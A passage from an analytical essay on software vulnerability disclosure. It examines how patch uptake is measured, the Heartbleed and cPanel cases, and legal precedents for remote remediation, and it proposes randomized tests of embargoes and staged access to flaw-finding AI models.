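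But a pause would also leave defenders unaware of other weaknesses that a rival might find first. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems, so a research team it oversees might find weaknesses that the agency would rather use than report. Restricting the finished attacks while research continues seems better, as long as the companies can keep the attacks secret until most owners have switched.

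## Patch uptake and evidence on harm

Keeping an attack secret until most owners are safe requires a way to tell when that has happened. For ordinary patches, researchers usually scan the internet and read the version number each server reports. The resulting totals are much rougher than they look.

### Counting patched PHP servers

The scanning company Censys continually collects data on services it can reach over the public internet (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025, *Censys*). After the October patches, it used its scans for a public *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*. Censys counts an upgrade when a service that used to report a vulnerable version of PHP first reports a fixed one, so the owner installed the fix sometime between the two scans. The tracker also groups servers by how many releases behind they are. An owner one release behind probably updates regularly, while one six releases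 behind may not patch for months.

Administrators can stop PHP from reporting its version, and Censys lets readers include or leave out services whose version is unknown. Leaving them out can bias estimates of patch uptake, because administrators who hide the version may also patch sooner. Censys had a similar problem in April 2026 with cPanel, a program that hosting companies and their customers use to manage websites. According to Censys' *April 30 Advisory*, most cPanel servers did not report a version, and those that did were mostly on old branches with no published fix. An estimate based only on the servers that reported a version would probably have been too low.

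A server's version number can make it look vulnerable even after it has been patched. Red Hat, for example, usually backports a security fix, which means adding it to the older version that customers already run, so the server may still report the old number. Suppose owners patch 500 of 1,000 vulnerable servers within a week, 300 of them with backported fixes that leave the reported version number unchanged. A scan that relies on version numbers would count 200 servers as patched, or 20%, when the true figure is 50%.

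Calculating uptake also requires a starting total, and estimates for PHP ranged from 5.1 million internet addresses to 22.6 million systems. If two million systems were still vulnerable after a week, uptake would be about 61% using the lower total and 91% using the higher one. OffSeq's estimate that millions of servers remained vulnerable is compatible with either rate. The only reliable way to tell whether a server is patched is to inspect the installed package, which outsiders cannot do.

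### How quickly organisations patch

Qualys, whose vulnerability scanners examine software from inside its customers' networks, supplied more than a billion repair records for Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*. The records cover flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities over four annual editions of the report. Abbasi (2026) writes in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind.

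A company can repair more flaws each year and still leave more open if the total number of flaws grows. If it repairs 600 of 1,000 exploited flaws one year and 900 of 2,000 the next, it has repaired 50% more, but the number left open has risen from 400 to 1,100.

Verizon's 2024 edition reported that organisations took about 55 days to repair half of the flaws on CISA's list once patches were available, and that about 8% were still open after a year. In the earlier example of a million systems, a halving time of 55 days instead of 20 would raise the number of compromises from about 28,900 to about 79,000. If owners kept halving the unpatched share every 55 days, only 1% would remain after a year, so the reported 8% means that some systems are much harder to patch than others.

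Bitsight, which scans organisations from outside, found an even slower pace in 2024. The median time to repair a flaw on CISA's list was 174 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Patching may be faster in Verizon's data partly because organisations that pay for an internal scanner take it more seriously. Both sets of figures predate the surge in AI-found flaws. An organisation that needed months to fix each flaw then is unlikely to meet a three-day deadline now without changing how it works.

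### The systems that patches miss

PHP's developers released official fixes only for version 8.2 and later. *PHP Core RCE Zero Day CVE-2026-109618/109619 Critical Fix* (Webb, 2026) estimates that about 884,000 hosts ran older versions and would get no fix. This was too pessimistic, because adapted fixes exist for some of those versions. However, a host's owner has to know about the adapted fix and install it.

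Many owners were already running outdated software before anyone found the flaws. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* (2026) reports that over 70% of publicly reachable WordPress installations ran outdated versions of PHP. In March 2026, Shadowserver counted over 511,000 copies of Microsoft's web server IIS that had reached the end of normal support. More than 227,000 of these were too old even for Microsoft's extended security updates.

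PHP also runs inside devices other than conventional web servers. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria lists home routers, network storage and company appliances with web-based control pages, and considers them a low priority as long as untrusted networks cannot reach them. That condition matters because the 25 machines in the most serious known PHP2Shell attack were firewalls. The owner of such a device can't install a new PHP package and has to wait for an update from the manufacturer, which may have stopped supporting the model.

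Some owners don't know what software they run, or can't change it. A bakery may pay a design agency for its website, and the agency may rent space from a hosting company that chooses the PHP version. The bakery's owner may not know the site uses PHP. *Firefighting PHP2Shell for Agencies at Scale* (Taylor, 2026) describes agencies with clients spread across many hosts. The agencies had to work out which sites were vulnerable, chase the right host for each, and recognise PHP versions with backported fixes.

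This dependence on hosts can also help. Censys found 59 million WordPress sites on about one million internet addresses, so an administrator who updates one shared server can protect dozens of site owners who would not have acted themselves.

### Reaching the remaining systems

A backported fix helps owners who cannot upgrade without breaking their programs, though each old version adds to the maintainers' work. Free fixes for unsupported versions may also encourage owners to put off upgrading. For a flaw as serious as PHP2Shell, that risk seems acceptable, because an owner who ignored years of warnings is unlikely to upgrade in the week after publication.

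Automatic updates reach owners who pay no attention, but only for the software that the updater controls. WordPress has installed minor security releases by default since 2013, but it cannot update the PHP version it runs on. A router may need its owner to start the update from a settings page the owner has never opened. Automatic updates also spread a bad patch quickly, so they need to go to small groups first, with waits before wider release, as Windows and Chrome updates do.

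Another option is to tell owners directly, as the nonprofit Shadowserver routinely does for exposed systems. Its *Vulnerable HTTP Report* advises recipients to install the fix and also look for signs of a break-in, because attackers already exploit many of the listed flaws.

The best-known test of direct notification followed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in April 2014. The flaw let anyone read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Three weeks after disclosure, Durumeric and colleagues scanned for servers that were still vulnerable and looked up their network operators (*The Matter of Heartbleed*, 2014). They left out apparent embedded devices, divided the operators at random into two groups, and emailed one group immediately and the other more than a week later.

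Before the second group got its email, 39.5% of the notified group had patched, compared with 26.8% of the other group. The researchers chose the groups at random, so the emails very likely caused this 47% increase, or about 13 percentage points. But about 60% of the notified group still had not patched.

Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) found a similar effect in *You've Got Vulnerability*, which tested different messages about three other security problems. Detailed messages sent directly to the people responsible led an additional 11% of contacts to act, compared with a group that received nothing, but most contacts still did nothing. Email takes so little effort that even a small improvement is worth having, but it will not help with a forgotten server whose listed administrator left years ago.

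### Using a flaw to repair a system

The remaining option for such systems is the one OpenAI asked about, in which operators or governments use the flaw itself to repair machines they own or manage. For example, a water company that has lost the password to a remote controller might be able to get back in only through the flaw.

The nearest legal precedent is an FBI operation in 2021. Attackers had broken into Microsoft Exchange email servers and installed web shells, small programs that let them return and run commands. Many owners removed the web shells, but hundreds remained. In April, a federal court in Texas authorised the FBI to enter the affected US servers without asking the owners first. The FBI copied each web shell as evidence, then sent a command through it that made the server delete the shell.

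That operation was narrower than the one OpenAI describes. The FBI used access the criminals had left open and removed only their program. It did not patch Exchange or search for other malware, so the owners still had to do both. The warrant also relied on a rule for investigations in which criminals have already damaged computers in at least five court districts. That rule would not cover a vulnerable server that nobody has attacked, and replacing its owner's software is hard to describe as searching for or seizing evidence.

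The FBI went a little further in 2024 when it removed Russian intelligence malware from home and office routers. It also changed the routers' firewall rules to block remote administration, but owners could reverse the change. A patch may be much harder to reverse.

The water company's legal position differs because it owns the controller and can authorise the entry itself. It may still need permission from the manufacturer or from a telecoms company whose network it uses. The practical danger is greater than the legal one, since an exploit that corrupts memory can crash the device, and nobody can log in to restore it. The company should therefore try the repair on an identical controller first and have an engineer on site.

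To patch other people's servers, a government would need clearer legal authority, a way to notify owners, and someone to pay for any damage the patches cause. Without these, asking the internet provider to disconnect a dangerous server is usually safer.

### Who heard about Heartbleed early

Heartbleed is one of the best-documented cases of a few organisations getting a fix before everyone else. A Google researcher found the bug on 21 March 2014, and Google patched its own servers that day. Cloudflare learned of it on 31 March and OpenSSL's developers on 1 April. Akamai, which delivers web pages for many large companies, had patched by 4 April. Some Linux distributors learned of it only on 6 April, the day before it was made public.

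The Finnish security firm Codenomicon found the same flaw on 2 April, after the faulty code had been in public releases for two years. OpenSSL's developers learned of this second discovery on 7 April and published the fix that day because they took the coincidence as a sign that others might find the flaw too.

The choice of early recipients was haphazard. Yahoo, Stack Overflow and the search engine DuckDuckGo were still vulnerable the day after publication. Durumeric and colleagues estimated that between 24% and 55% of encrypted websites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable.

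Patching was unusually fast. All of the 100 most popular sites were safe within 48 hours. Among the top million, 11% of encrypted sites were still vulnerable after two days, by which time owners had fixed about half to four-fifths of the affected sites. Progress slowed after about two weeks, and 3% remained vulnerable almost two months after disclosure. The researchers also found the flaw in more than 70 embedded device models and software packages.

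The Heartbleed figures are more reliable than version counts because a scanner could test a server for the bug with a harmless request. A similar test for PHP2Shell would have to interfere with the server's memory, which comes close to attacking it.

After patching, site owners also had to replace their encryption keys and certificates, because an attacker who had already copied a key could keep using it. Only 10% of the sites that were vulnerable after two days replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of those that did kept the old key. Counts of patched servers therefore overstated the public's safety.

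Durumeric and colleagues searched traffic recorded at four sites and found no attacks before disclosure. Attempts began less than a day later and came from almost 700 sources. This suggests that Google, Cloudflare and Akamai patched early enough to protect their users from the widespread attacks. But the study didn't compare break-ins at organisations told early with those at organisations told later, so it cannot show how much harm the early notice prevented. The recorded traffic could also have missed targeted attacks elsewhere.

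### How disclosure changes attacks

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues combined records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus to examine how publishing a flaw affects vendors. They estimated that publication made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. For example, if a vendor's daily chance of releasing a patch rose from 1% to 2.5%, the average wait would fall from 100 days to 40.

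This supports deadlines for vendors but says less about overloaded volunteers.

Attackers also respond to publication. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) used attacks on decoy computers to compare flaws that were secret, public without a patch, and public with one. Attacks spiked and then declined after a patch was released for a secret flaw. When the flaw was already public, a patch reduced attacks at first. This may be because attackers learn about a secret flaw from its patch but learn little new from a patch for a flaw they already know.

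*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraș, 2012) reports much larger changes. The study used data from 11 million computers to examine 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. These attacks lasted 312 days on average before the flaw became public, after which the number of attacks increased up to 100,000-fold.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) provides the closest evidence on how to disclose a flaw. It uses intrusion-detection alerts from client organisations of an American security company to compare flaws that finders published immediately with flaws that they disclosed in a more limited way. Immediate disclosure brought the first attack sooner and made attacks spread faster and reach more organisations. An earlier version of the paper, which covered 960 clients, found a slight increase in the number of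 organisations attacked.

The total volume of attacks, however, did not change. Limited disclosure mainly delayed attacks, so how much it helps depends on how many owners patch during the delay. In the example of a million systems, a ten-day delay prevented about 8,500 compromises, but it would have prevented none if every owner had started patching ten days later.

Mitra and Ransbotham also found that immediate disclosure did more harm when many other flaws were becoming public. Defenders were probably too busy to respond to each one. This is worrying now that disclosures have passed 10,000 a month.

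All these studies are limited because nobody chose at random which flaws were published and which were kept secret. A researcher may publish a flaw at once because it is easy to exploit, in which case attackers would have used it quickly anyway. Detection systems also recognise known attacks best, so they miss more of the attacks that happen before disclosure. None of the studies tested early access for selected organisations, and the attackers in them had no AI models to read patches.

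### Four cases compared

Unlike the fixes for Heartbleed, React2Shell and PHP2Shell, cPanel's April 2026 fix came with almost no advance notice. The flaw let anyone take over a server's control panel without a password. According to field notes by rfxn (2026), a maker of security tools for web servers, cPanel posted a notice for hosting companies on the afternoon of 28 April and released the patch about four and a half hours later. That evening, rfxn worked out the flaw from the patch. The CVE and a working exploit became public the next day.

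The attacks began before publication. rfxn saw probes from five addresses on 23 April, and a news report reposted by Fixed Intel says that attackers had probably been exploiting the flaw since late February. After publication, the attempts rfxn recorded rose more than tenfold. webhosting.today (2026) reports that by 4 May, 7,135 servers confirmed as running cPanel or its companion program had files left by the Sorry ransomware. Censys' *The cPanel Situation Is…* counts 1,052,657 cPanel hosts, 9,595 of them taking part in malicious activity.

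| | Advance warning | First known attack | Patch uptake | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell, 2026 | Ten weeks of preparation, close to 100 vendors | Attempt four days before the patch | Uncertain, with millions of servers still vulnerable by one estimate | 25 compromised servers |
| React2Shell, 2025 | Up to four days, mainly large hosts | Attempts within hours of disclosure | Uncertain, with over 77,000 vulnerable addresses found | More than 60 organisations by mid-December |
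| Heartbleed, 2014 | Up to 17 days, a few large companies | Less than a day after disclosure | 11% of popular encrypted sites vulnerable after two days, 3% after almost two months | About 900 Canadian taxpayers' numbers, possibly 4.5 million US patients' records |
| cPanel, 2026 | A few hours, hosting companies | Probably about two months before the patch | Uncertain, because most servers hide their version | At least 7,135 servers with ransomware files |

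In the three recent cases, known damage was greater when advance warning was shorter, as supporters of staged disclosure would expect. But the flaws also differed in how hard they were to exploit. cPanel's flaw gave attackers administrative access directly, while exploiting PHP2Shell required arranging a server's memory in the right way. Germany's cyber security agency had expected attackers to move much faster after the PHP release, its vice-president says in Constantin (2026), *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Since the people planning the defence were surprised, their preparation probably does not fully explain why attackers were slower than expected.

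The amount of warning also depends on the danger. Maintainers shorten or abandon an embargo when attackers are already using a flaw, so the cases with little warning include many where attacks had already begun. Suppose early notice always prevents 40% of compromises. A flaw that is easy to exploit leads to 10,000 compromises without notice and 6,000 with it, while one that is hard to exploit leads to 100 and 60. If maintainers give early notice only for the hard flaw, someone who compares the two cases sees 60 compromises against 10,000 and concludes that notice prevents more than 99% of them.

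The damage figures use different units. The Canadian figure counts people, the React figure counts organisations that one security company confirmed, and the PHP and cPanel figures count servers. cPanel's owner says its software hosts 60 million domains, which is about 57 for each host Censys counted, so a modest number of compromised hosts could affect hundreds of thousands of domains.

Most of the figures are also too low, by an unknown amount. Ransomware is easy to count because it leaves visible files, but spies try to leave no trace, and Heartbleed attacks usually left none in a server's ordinary logs. The table lists the largest loss linked to Heartbleed, from the hospital company Community Health Systems, as possible because an outside security firm made the connection and the company did not confirm it.

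Nobody can observe which attacks would have succeeded without a patch. A blocked request might have failed anyway, and an attacker who reads that most large hosts are protected may never send a request.

Comparisons within a single case avoid some of these difficulties, because every server faces the same flaw. Attackers tried to exploit the servers that rfxn observed with defences in place before cPanel's flaw became public, but none of the later stages of the attack followed. The number of addresses attacking cPanel servers also fell from 44,000 on 30 April as large hosting companies finished patching. Both observations suggest that early protection works, though an owner who acts a day before everyone else probably has better security in other ways, and attackers may have turned to other targets after taking the easiest servers.

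### Measuring the breaches that did not happen

No 2026 study appears to measure how many breaches Project Glasswing or a similar programme has prevented. Anthropic counted flaws found, reported and patched, and Epoch AI examined disclosures and the model's abilities. Patching a flaw prevents a breach only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used it.

A hosting company could run a fairer test of early patching. Suppose it has 60,000 similar servers and can patch only half of them during an embargo. It could choose that half at random, patch the rest in the week after publication, and check both halves for break-ins in the same way. If attackers compromise 0.1% of unpatched servers a day and the second half waits an average of three and a half days, the company would expect about 105 break-ins in the second half and almost none in the first.

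The lottery is fair to customers only if the company can't patch everything in time. The company should put filters and other emergency protection on all the servers, so the test would measure what early patching adds to that protection, not the full effect of early patching.

For a flaw like PHP2Shell, the same test would probably find nothing. The 25 known compromises are about five per million PHP addresses on the lower estimate. At that rate, 30,000 servers would have about 0.15 compromises, so the most likely result is zero in both groups. Researchers would need to combine results from many companies and many flaws to detect a difference.

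Where a lottery is impossible, researchers could use chance differences in timing. One Linux distributor may have a package ready at publication while another takes two more days, for reasons unrelated to its users. Comparing similar servers on the two systems would show how much the delay mattered. If a maintainer gives early notice only to hosts with at least 10,000 servers, researchers could also compare companies just above and just below that size, which should otherwise be similar.

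Such comparisons can still overstate the benefit to the public. If attackers who find the first group patched attack the second group instead, the difference between the groups grows even though the total number of victims stays the same. Researchers would also have to track that total.

Comparing early and late servers also doesn't measure the risk of a leak or rediscovery during the embargo, because that risk affects both groups. Finders would have to vary the length of the embargo between flaws to measure it. Anthropic, which has reported more than 5,000 flaws, could randomly assign comparable ones to embargoes of 30 or 45 days and count how often attackers learned of a flaw before its embargo ended.

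Even 5,000 flaws may be too few for a reliable comparison. If attackers exploit 0.23% of them, the rate Google observed for flaws disclosed in 2026, that would be about 12 flaws, or six in each group. A difference of two or three between the groups could easily be due to chance. Independent rediscoveries by researchers are probably more common, so finders could learn sooner whether the extra 15 days lead to more of them, and use the result to estimate the risk from attackers.

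More projects want help than Anthropic and OpenAI can give at once, so the companies could test staged access to AI models by drawing lots among similar projects on a waiting list. Researchers could then follow the selected projects and those still waiting for a year, counting the flaws that attackers exploited and measuring how long each project took to release patches. The existing Glasswing partners make a poor test group because Anthropic chose them for their importance, which also gives attackers a reason to target them.
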